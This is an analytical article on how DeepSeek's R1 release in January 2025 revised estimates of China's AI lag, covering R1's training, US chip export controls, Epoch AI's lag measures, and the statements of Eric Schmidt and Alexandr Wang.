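# How the DeepSeek R1 release revised expert estimates of China's AI lag

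## What DeepSeek released and how a lag is measured

R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) said it was "on par with" o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released the month before. In the following weeks, well-known people in technology and politics said that China trailed the United States in AI by much less than they had thought. People usually summarize this change as estimates falling from years to months.

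That summary treats as one group people who changed their minds at different times and about different things. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he had changed his mind in November 2024, two months before R1. In a forum post from the same month, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, the writer gave up the belief that Chinese companies were at least a year behind, based on an early preview. Others spoke up only after 27 January 2025, when shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell sharply. Some compared models, some compared chips, and a few did both in one sentence. Working out who learned what from R1 requires the order of events, a rough idea of how DeepSeek built the model, and a definition of what people were estimating.

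### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview into its chatbot |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 in ChatGPT |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek announces V3, the general model underneath R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall 17% |

When OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview, it also published test results for the next version, which was still in development. OpenAI therefore already had a better model than the public could use, and a lag measured between release dates omits that lead. Ten weeks after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) claimed that R1-Lite-Preview matched it on two mathematics benchmarks and promised to publish the model itself later.

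V3 drew less public attention, but specialists noticed it at once. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*, the programmer Willison called it very significant before DeepSeek had announced it. He pointed to a programming test run by Paul Gauthier, on which V3 came second to o1. Anyone following the field closely therefore had two pieces of evidence about DeepSeek, from November and December, before R1 came out.

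R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after o1. Either number could be called the lag, depending on which of these two American models R1 matched. The research group Epoch AI has since scored R1 between the two models.

### How V3 became R1

The longest and most expensive stage of making a language model produces a base model, a network that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek (2024) trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. A base model continues text but doesn't dependably answer questions, so developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some rule or judge scores them, and training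 makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe what DeepSeek did with the V3 base model. They first left out the stage of learning from examples altogether and went straight to reinforcement learning, which gave them an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step took 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic, all with answers that a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer was right (for programming, if the code passed a set of tests) and another, with equal weight, for laying out the reasoning in the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

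advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, so their rewards differ only by whether the answer is right, and 4 of them are right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets hard questions right some of the time.

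R1-Zero began as V3's base model, which solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero solved 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, though nobody had given it worked examples of checking one's own work at this stage. It may have seen such examples earlier, since Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training text already contained a great deal of written-out reasoning.

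R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning again with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate many more examples, kept the correct ones, and added material on writing and general questions, for a total of about 800,000 examples. After training on these, DeepSeek ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely better than R1-Zero. Its rating on problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces was 2,029, up from R1-Zero's 1,444, and it improved greatly on tests of general conversation.

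The main reinforcement-learning runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 for R1. Guo and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for the runs and creating training examples at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. The hours leave out failed experiments and years of preparation, but they suggest that a company with a strong base model can quickly follow a leader into reasoning models once it knows that the approach works. The lag may be much shorter in competition mathematics than in other work, because the method works best where a program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues report no huge improvement over V3 in software engineering, where checking was slow and they had done little of this training.

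### What DeepSeek gave away and what it could buy

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, meaning it published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware could download and run the model. The licence allows people to modify R1 and sell what they make from it. OpenAI kept o1's weights private and sold access to the model. Open weights matter for measuring the lag mainly because outsiders could test R1's performance themselves instead of relying on DeepSeek's claims.

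The licence also allows distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this itself, training six small existing models on R1's examples to make them better reasoners. Distillation complicates the idea of a lag because a follower can learn from a leader's answers without repeating the leader's work. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of training V3's base model, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Nobody has shown how much V3 gained from those pages.

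Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, most of them designed by Nvidia. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted which of these chips companies may sell to China. The controls barred the H100, the leading chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, so Nvidia made the H800, a version with slower connections between chips that stayed within the limits. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) describes how new rules in October 2023 extended the restrictions to the H800. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports the US government's reason for the new rules, which was that the original ones had let China buy chips that could train models nearly as well as the best. Nvidia later designed a weaker Hopper chip, the H20, to comply with the tightened rules.

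A Chinese company could therefore buy H800s legally for about a year. Guo and colleagues say they trained R1 on 512 of them, after small trials on the A100, an older chip that was on open sale in China until 2022. DeepSeek could have done this without breaching the controls, but the description doesn't establish what other chips it owned. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China’s DeepSeek*, wrote on the day of the market fall that the company's access to advanced hardware remained unclear, and CSIS had already reported that smaller Chinese firms were smuggling in restricted chips. People who discussed R1 often confused the claim that DeepSeek trained it on chips that are now banned with the separate claim that DeepSeek obtained chips illegally.

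### Time, scores and inputs

The lag is the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score up to then and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

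Under this rule, the lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops all at once. Someone who estimates the lag in the week of a big Chinese release will find it near its lowest point and may mistake an ordinary drop for a permanent change. This could account for some of the surprise in January 2025.

People often report a gap in scores as if it were a lag. The two can come apart badly, as an invented example with two tests marked out of 100 shows:

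| | Best US model today | Best Chinese model today | When a US model first reached the Chinese score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A, slow progress | 90 | 88 | 12 months ago | 2 points | 12 months |
| Test B, fast progress | 90 | 60 | 3 months ago | 30 points | 3 months |

The Chinese model is a year behind on test A, where the scores are almost equal, and only three months behind on test B, where its score is far lower. Any test on which most good models score close to full marks will give results like test A's, so a chart of near-identical bars is weak evidence of a short lag.

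Real scores have the same problem. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning training have gained about 6. A gap of seven points equals six months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. Even the right average rate can give the wrong lag. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures differ probably because the frontier, the most capable models publicly available at a given date, moves in jumps, so measuring a lag requires looking up when models were released.

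The scores are also imprecise. V3's score is 133.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 128.6 to 135.6. That range covers seven points, or more than a year of progress at the slower rate, so any estimate of the lag to the nearest month deserves some suspicion.

A lag can also be measured in inputs, such as chips, money, electricity and engineers. China can be far behind in these and close behind in models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. There's no agreed way to convert a tenfold difference in spending into a number of years. The position of China's own chip industry is a separate question, since Chinese developers can train on American chips when they can get them, as DeepSeek did. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about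 to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects them to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, largely because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable.

Inputs matter mostly for predicting how the lag will change. One person can believe that Chinese models were only months behind in early 2025 and that a shortage of chips would make them fall further back. Another can believe that China's chip industry is years behind but that this will matter less than Washington hopes. They can therefore give very different answers to "how far behind is China?" without disagreeing about any model.

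### Three questions for each revision

Call any public statement about the size of the lag an estimate, with or without a number in it, and call a change in one person's estimate between two dated statements a revision. Many of the statements that people remember from January 2025 turn out to be estimates with no earlier one to set beside them, in which case nobody can say how far the speaker moved. For the genuine revisions, it helps to ask three things:

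- Did it come before or after the evidence that the speaker cites?
- Does it rest on something that other people can check?
- Does it run with the speaker's interests or against them?

The date of a revision helps show whether R1 could have caused it. R1 can't have caused a revision made in November 2024, though R1-Lite-Preview might have contributed to one made late that month. A revision from the last days of January 2025 is harder to interpret, because by then the expert had seen both the model and the fall in share prices, and only the model is evidence about capability.

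Claims about China's AI lag are easier to check when they are specific. Anyone can test the claim "R1 matches o1 in mathematics" because it specifies two models and a subject. "China has caught up" could mean nearly anything, so the person who said it can defend it whatever happens. A claim about how many chips DeepSeek secretly owns is specific, but outsiders have no good way to test it.

Almost everyone who spoke about the lag had an interest in the answer. A company that sells chips gains if governments conclude that export controls have failed. An American AI developer may gain if governments conclude that the controls need tightening, and a supplier to the US government may gain from general alarm. Their estimates can still be right, and people with a stake in a question are often the ones who know most about it. But when there is only the speaker's word to go on, an estimate deserves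 less weight if it suits the speaker's interests and more if it goes against them. Independent evidence, where it exists, should take precedence. DeepSeek had a strong commercial reason to say that R1 was as good as o1, but it also published the weights, which let other people test the model, so its motives soon mattered much less than their results.

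## Eric Schmidt: a revision made before R1

Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later advised the US government on technology for years. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which asked for $40 billion as a "modest down payment" on AI in its final report in March 2021 (Fortune, 2023). By his own account, he also worked for chip export controls under both the Trump and Biden administrations. So when he said in late 2024 that he had been wrong about China's lag, he was also admitting that a policy he had supported hadn't done what he expected.

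### Two or three years behind, for want of chips

In October 2023 Schmidt spoke at Harvard with the political scientist Graham Allison. According to Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*, he said that China had come late to the AI race, was struggling to find enough Chinese text for training, and was having trouble keeping up because it had lost access to the best chips a year earlier. He put China "a couple years behind" but predicted that it would win. So he did not treat the American lead as safe even then, and a year later he revised only his estimate of how soon China would catch up.

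The figure of two years was already old. Schmidt later told CNN that he had given it on the same programme in about late 2022. In PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), he also said that a trip to China with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had convinced him that China was about two years behind. That trip must have been around the middle of 2023. In Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he recalled that nearly all the work he saw on his most recent visit to China had started from Western open-source models. Few Americans could have collected this evidence, but it goes out of date quickly in a field where a leading model can lose its place within months.

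In May 2024 he raised the figure a little. According to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*, he told the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a technology fair in Washington, that the United States was ahead by "two or three years, probably", which in his world was "an eternity". He named the shortage of chips as China's biggest obstacle. He used almost the same words in a Bloomberg interview on the sidelines, recorded in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, and added that he expected the lead to last for a while.

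By Epoch AI's measure, the lag peaked that month at 14 months. Schmidt named no models and cited no tests, so nobody can tell which systems he was comparing. He may have been counting unreleased American models, but those would have had to add between ten months and nearly two years to the lead. It seems more likely that he was repeating an earlier estimate supported by a theory about chips. If so, his later change of mind partly corrected an estimate that had been too high all along.

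### Dating the change

The earliest firm date for the revision is Monday 18 November 2024, when Schmidt was back at Harvard with Allison. Mao and Patel reported in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*) that he had said the United States was falling behind, and they wrote of China's "newfound lead". That would be a large change from six months earlier, when he had put the United States two or three years ahead.

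However, the reporters do not directly quote Schmidt saying that China was ahead. They quote him as saying that Chinese firms "appear to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off", and that even a lead of a few months could be amplified. Both remarks fit a near-tie at least as well as a Chinese lead. Six days later he said on television that the Chinese were "very close", and he spoke of China beating the United States as something that might happen. The claim that America trailed was probably the reporters' interpretation of the talk.

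DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview, the early version of R1, two days after the Harvard event. The preview therefore can't have started Schmidt's revision unless he had advance word of it, which nobody has suggested.

A Bloomberg interview from about the same time may explain his revision. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". In the previous couple of weeks, he said, China had produced rivals to the best American models, which he had never thought possible. He named Alibaba's Qwen and a model that appears in the transcript as "Hongyong", most likely Tencent's Hunyuan.

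The interview is undated, but it was prompted by Schmidt's book *Genesis*, which came out on 19 November according to Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt ’76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024). Tencent had released a large version of Hunyuan in the first week of that month. A date in mid or late November would fit both facts. Schmidt did not mention any DeepSeek model in the quoted passage.

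In an interview broadcast on 24 November on CNN (2024), Schmidt told the journalist Fareed Zakaria that the two-year advantage "looks like it's over". He said China had released three models in the last month that were as powerful as the American ones. Zakaria, who told viewers that he was a senior adviser to Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, didn't ask which three. Two were presumably Qwen and Hunyuan. The third could have been R1-Lite-Preview, but this is a guess. That model came out four days before the broadcast, and Schmidt may have recorded the interview before then.

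The case for DeepSeek's influence is stronger in December. In a 15 December interview that ABC News titled *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a 'remarkable' speed* (2024), Schmidt gave DeepSeek as an example of a Chinese program that seemed to have caught up. DeepSeek did not release V3 until 11 days later, or R1 until more than a month later. It had older models, but he probably meant R1-Lite-Preview, which DeepSeek had just presented as a match for OpenAI's o1-preview. An early version of R1 therefore seems to have strengthened a revision that he had begun without it.

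### What the chips were supposed to prevent

Schmidt said at Harvard that software is "almost impossible to bottle", so Chinese companies would eventually learn how the Americans trained their models. American policy therefore had to target hardware, which is harder to copy. A company that knows exactly how to train a leading model can still fail if it lacks fast processors and fast connections between them. Schmidt and others expected controls on both to hold China back, and he said they did for a while. Then Chinese companies produced models that they shouldn't have had the hardware to train if the controls had worked as expected. He concluded that they had found enough hardware.

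He suggested several ways they might have done so. At Harvard he mentioned government subsidies, which he said America doesn't use in the same way, and more plentiful electricity for training. On CNN he cited enormous amounts of money and very real talent, but conceded that "we don't fully know".

The central inference, that a company that has trained a model had enough chips to train it, is hard to fault. It's a weaker argument about the export controls in general, because matching an existing model may take much less hardware than building the next one. November 2024 was also early to call the controls a failure, since the tighter rules had been in force for only about a year and the H800s that Chinese companies had already bought still worked.

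His word "assemble" has also caused some confusion. Mao and Patel took him to mean that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own. That is a far bigger claim than the one in the quotation, which could describe a company collecting Nvidia chips wherever it could get them. Only the second reading fits DeepSeek, which trained R1 on Nvidia's chips.

Schmidt was also unclear about whether he had misjudged China or China had changed. In the PBS interview, broadcast on 13 December, he said he had been convinced of a two-year lag and that "unfortunately, I was wrong". Two days later on ABC, he said China had caught up in the last six months, a remark that Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems* also reported. If China was two years behind in mid-June and level in mid-December, its developers covered two and a half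 years of American progress in half a year, five times as fast as the Americans. Starting from three years behind, they would have needed to go seven times as fast. It is much easier to believe that the earlier estimate was wrong.

Schmidt also gave differing accounts of how far China had caught up. On PBS he said the Chinese had "gotten very close to our top models" and were going to catch up, while on ABC he seemed to say they already had. He gave no number for either statement and cited no scores, but he did name models, which makes his revision easier to examine than the estimate it replaced.

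### The "turning point" article

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, Schmidt wrote in *The Washington Post* that DeepSeek's rise was "a turning point" in the global AI race. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarized his argument in *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025). Schmidt wrote that China could now compete with the big American companies using fewer resources, and that the United States should respond with more open-source AI. He also wanted more investment in infrastructure, including Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced a week earlier, and asked the leading American laboratories to share their training methods.

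Some coverage presented Schmidt's revision as an admission prompted by R1. TelecomLive's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt may have got America-China AI arms race*, published on 30 January, reported that he had admitted he might have underestimated China. It said the emergence of DeepSeek had challenged his claim of the year before that America was two to three years ahead. It didn't mention his earlier remarks at Harvard or on Bloomberg, CNN, PBS and ABC. Anyone who read only that article would have concluded that R1 had changed his mind, although he had been saying on television for two months that he was wrong. *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek 'turning point' for AI race*, a version of the Xinhua report published by China's state broadcaster CGTN, also left out the earlier interviews, but it didn't claim that he had revised anything.

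R1 may also have changed Schmidt's mind about open-source AI. At Harvard in October 2023, he had proposed trying to control its use and called its spread an unsolved problem. In the Noema interview, he complained that openly released models go straight to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But in January 2025, he urged America to release more of them. He repeated the point in February around the time of the AI summit in Paris, where, Benzinga reported, he warned that China would lead in open-source AI if the West didn't do more. He also worried that Western universities wouldn't be able to afford closed models.

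This shift came after R1 and may have been caused by it. Once anyone could download a strong Chinese model, American restraint no longer kept such models out of circulation. Schmidt still had his old worry, though. In Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (5 February 2025), he said that DeepSeek had created "a problem of proliferation", because evil people could now use it too. The two views are compatible, but they favor opposing policies.

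### Back to a year or two, then down to six months

By September 2025, Schmidt was again describing China as held back by its hardware. If China had caught up by December 2024, his later estimates of its lag should have stayed near zero. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) summarizes him as saying that American chip restrictions had slowed China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or surpasses people at mental work generally. He thought Chinese companies excelled at putting AI into practical use and that their open models gave them an advantage in winning users abroad. A machine-written summary by WordSpike, apparently of the same talk, lists China's shallow capital markets as another obstacle.

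That may not contradict what he had said in 2024. A country can have models nearly as good as the best available and still lack the computing power for a far more ambitious project. But he made the comparison harder to follow by moving from one question to the other without giving a figure for either.

His clearest later estimate comes from a talk posted online on 13 May 2026, shortly after DeepSeek released its V4 model. The exact wording is uncertain because CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026) is a machine transcript. Schmidt said that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind, and that the latest analysis put it within about six months. He added that six months was no time at all in his industry.

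The first half of that statement is odd, because a year before May 2026 was spring 2025, a few months after he had told ABC that China seemed to have caught up and had called DeepSeek a turning point. Perhaps he returned to a longer estimate once the excitement over R1 had passed, or perhaps he was thinking of general intelligence again. He may also have misremembered, and dated an opinion he held in 2024 to 2025. In any case, his 2026 account doesn't fit the usual story that the events of January 2025 permanently reduced expert estimates from years to months.

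If Schmidt's recollection is right, his estimate of China's lag fell from about two years to almost nothing, rose to one or two years, and then fell to six months. Epoch AI's measured lag moved much less. Both of his low estimates came within weeks of strong Chinese releases, when a measured lag is near its lowest.

Schmidt's account of the export controls also changed. At Harvard in 2024 he spoke of their success in the past tense. In May 2026 he said that they had been fairly successful and had only recently become less effective, because Chinese developers were using clever software to get close to the best American models on slower Chinese Ascend chips. He still said that he had strongly supported the policy. Chinese developers' use of Chinese chips would be a more serious problem for the export controls than a stock of Nvidia chips bought before the rules changed, because a stockpile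 runs down.

### His interests and what he asked for

Schmidt usually attached a request to his estimates, and the requests changed less than the estimates did.

| Date | Where he put China | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | A couple of years behind | Some control over open-source AI |
| May 2024 | Two or three years behind | No premature regulation |
| 13 December 2024 | Very close | Freedom for American companies to innovate as quickly as possible |
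| 15 December 2024 | Apparently level | More money, hardware and people for the West |
| 28 January 2025 | At a "turning point" | More open-source AI, more infrastructure, shared training methods |
| May 2026 | About six months behind | International agreement on limits for powerful models, and more automation in the US military |

Schmidt wanted light regulation both when America was far ahead, so that it wouldn't waste its lead, and when China had drawn close, so that America could stay in front. He had used the same reasoning in April 2023 to oppose a proposed six-month pause in AI development, saying "it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Because his advice was much the same whatever the lag, he had little need to shade his estimate to support it. For the same reason, we can't use the advice to judge whether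 the estimate is right.

He did have a lot of money in the industry. Fortune (2020) reported that he had invested in AI start-ups and had a huge holding in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that he and various politicians appeared to be stoking fears of China to create urgency about federal funding. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, and in October 2026 Fortune put his windfall from it at $20 billion. He co-founded the non-profit that organizes the AI Expo (Fortune, 2025), where he gave his May 2024 estimate. Alarm about China helps to justify spending on American AI, and in that respect his November 2024 revision suited him.

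Some of his conduct doesn't fit that explanation, though. The AI Expo would have been an ideal place to sound the alarm, but he said there that America was ahead by an eternity. When he later reversed himself, he had to admit, repeatedly and on television, that controls he had lobbied for hadn't held China back as he had expected. And in March 2025 he joined Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks in warning that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*), which would be strange if he only wanted Washington to spend more.

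Schmidt probably believed what he said in November 2024, but his sincerity is poor evidence about the size of the lag, since he had presumably been just as sincere in May. The models he named are better evidence. Alibaba had published weights for Qwen models and Tencent for Hunyuan models, so people who doubted him could test them.

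## Alexandr Wang: parity with o1, reached on banned chips

Unlike Schmidt, Alexandr Wang could cite his own test results. In January 2025 he ran Scale AI, which he had founded in 2016 to supply AI developers with training data. Its customers included OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 23 January, three days after R1's release and four days before Nvidia's shares fell, he spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), a repost of CNBC's article, he said DeepSeek was "the top performing, or roughly on par with the best American models". He also said the company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the export controls barred from China.

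The first claim came from a test that other people could repeat, while Wang gave no source for the second.

### A lead without a number

Wang told CNBC that the United States had been ahead for "maybe the past decade", but that DeepSeek had released an "earth-shattering" model on Christmas Day, by which he meant V3, and had followed it with R1. He was describing how long the American lead had lasted, and did not say anywhere in the interview how large it had been.

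His earlier statements don't show how far behind he thought China was. In July 2023 he told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that China's armed forces were spending between 1% and 2% of their budget on AI and the Pentagon between 0.1% and 0.2% (Defense One, 2023). Time quoted him at the hearing as calling AI "China's Apollo project" and saying that China was spending three times more than America. The two comparisons are probably compatible. China's military budget is much smaller, so ten times the share could be about three times the money. But both comparisons are about spending, and a country can spend heavily because it is behind.

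In a written statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Wang warned of the advantage China would have in wargames "if the United States falls behind". That wording implies that America was still ahead, though Wang again didn't say by how much. He told Big Technology that Western AI had to dominate globally, and that the contest was over whether other countries would buy American or Chinese systems.

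Wang changed his estimate from an American lead to rough equality, but nobody can say whether it moved by months or years. He doesn't belong among the experts whose estimates fell from years to months, because he didn't give a number of years in any of these statements.

### Nine per cent on a very hard exam

Wang's evidence for parity was Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark released on the day of the interview. Scale AI built it with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The first version had 3,000 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. About 80% of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice, with at least five options.

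No model did well. Wang said as much on air, telling CNBC that none was getting above 10%. R1 can't read images, so it took only the text questions, which made up about 90% of the public set. The fair comparison is with other models' scores on those same questions:

| Model | All questions | Text questions only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 9.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.2% | 5.9% |
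| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 3.3% | 2.9% |

R1 led o1 on the text questions by half a point, or about 14 questions out of some 2,700. With scores near 9% on that many questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. That is more than twice the gap, so R1's first place could easily have been luck. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) similarly warns that most models did so poorly that small differences in accuracy don't meaningfully separate them. "Roughly on par" was therefore a fair description of the result, while "top performing" was true only of the raw scores.

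Guessing makes the low scores even harder to interpret, because a model could score up to about 4% by answering every multiple-choice question at random. Scores near zero also hide differences between models, just as near-perfect scores do. Two models that both fail nine questions in ten on this exam might differ greatly at ordinary office work or programming.

The exam was also biased in R1's favour, which matters more than the margin of error. To make it hard, its makers tested questions on a panel of existing models that included o1 but not R1. They accepted an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. This removed most of the questions that o1 could answer, so o1 could score mainly on those where its answers varied from one attempt to the next. The makers did not screen questions against R1 in this way, so if the two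 models had been equally good, R1 should have scored somewhat higher. It scored barely higher, which is compatible with R1 being a little weaker than o1.

Comparing R1 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is fairer, because neither reasoning model was on the panel. R1 beat it by 3.5 points, far more than chance would explain. Only OpenAI's model scored close to R1, and Wang was right that a Chinese company had reached the top group.

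R1 soon lost its place at the top. Fortune (2025) reported on 12 February that OpenAI's deep research had scored 26.6%, nearly three times the score of o1 or R1. The comparison wasn't like-for-like, because deep research is an agent that can search the web, but it also ran on o3, a stronger OpenAI model than o1. By 1 April, on the text-only leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), R1 shared fourth place with six other models at 8.57%, while the leader had 18.57%. R1's score had fallen by 0.8 points since January, more than the lead over o1 that had put it first. The model hadn't changed, so the most likely reason is that Scale AI had trimmed the question set and switched to a different model to mark the answers.

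Wang made the parity claim after R1's release and before the share-price fall, so the market's reaction can't have influenced him. Anyone could also check the claim by downloading R1 and the public questions and running the test again. It is less clear whether his interests favored the claim. He was promoting a new product, and a Chinese model at the top of the table helped the launch. But he was also saying publicly that a rival had matched the best work of OpenAI, one of his customers.

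### Fifty thousand H100s

The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, said Chinese executives at Davos kept telling him that better algorithms had kept them close to the Americans, even with "one hand tied behind our back". He asked Wang whether they were right. According to the transcript published by GoTranscript, Wang answered "yes and no" and said that Chinese laboratories had more H100s than people think. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", he said, adding that the company couldn't talk about them because they broke American rules.

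Wang didn't say where his understanding came from. Scale AI worked with most of the big American labs and with the US government, so he may have heard something others hadn't, but he may equally have been repeating industry gossip. He also treated DeepSeek's silence as a sign of guilt, although a company with no H100s would have had nothing to announce.

Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quoted the hedge "my understanding" in the article, but the headline left it out. On 27 January, the day of the market fall, Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, also without offering evidence. That evening, McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, reported the exchange as part of the case against DeepSeek's account of itself. Sherwood News was more careful and described most of the suspicions as apparently just speculation.

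Four days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, which they said was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Their total included the export-compliant H800s and H20s, and they put the number of H100s at about 10,000. If they were right, Wang had the total about right but misidentified most of the chips, an easy mistake to make in a live interview. The mistake matters because calling them all H100s implied that DeepSeek had obtained all of them illegally.

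Others thought DeepSeek's engineering was evidence against Wang's claim. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison (2025) quoted on 28 January, pointed out that DeepSeek had gone to great trouble to work around the slow connections between H800 chips, and thought the design made sense only for a company limited to H800s. The design is good evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, but weaker evidence that it owned no H100s, since it could have kept some for experiments or for serving customers.

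Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls, Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so, because proof of large-scale smuggling would have invited tighter rules on its sales.

Wang cited no evidence for his claim about chips, so we can't say whether the claim came before or after the evidence, and outsiders had no way to check it. The claim also suited the people he did business with. If DeepSeek had matched o1 on a small budget, investors would ask why American laboratories needed so many chips and so much data. A secret stockpile of H100s would explain DeepSeek's result without raising that question.

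### How one claim props up the other

Still, the best argument for taking Wang's claim about banned chips seriously is that it would explain parity with o1. According to the theory behind the export controls, a shortage of chips should have held DeepSeek back, but it had kept up. Either the theory was wrong or DeepSeek had the chips, and believing it had the chips requires less rethinking. McKenna also quoted Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment bank Baird, who doubted that DeepSeek could have built R1 on H800s.

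An invented example shows how far this reasoning can go. Suppose that before R1 someone saw a 20% chance that DeepSeek had a big hidden stock of H100s. Suppose they also thought that a laboratory with such a stock had a 50% chance of matching o1 by January, and one without it only a 10% chance. Once R1 matches o1, the probability of a hidden stock should rise to:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

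So parity alone can make hidden chips more likely than not. But if a lab without them had a 40% chance of matching o1, the same calculation puts the probability of hidden chips at only 24%, barely above the starting estimate. The result depends on how hard it was to match o1 with the hardware DeepSeek admitted to having.

Matching o1 was probably easier than Wang supposed. DeepSeek later reported using modest hardware to turn V3 into R1. Although Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, they attributed its speed mainly to the newness of reasoning models, which extra training could still improve greatly at little cost. They expected the lag to grow again as developers learned to spend more on this training.

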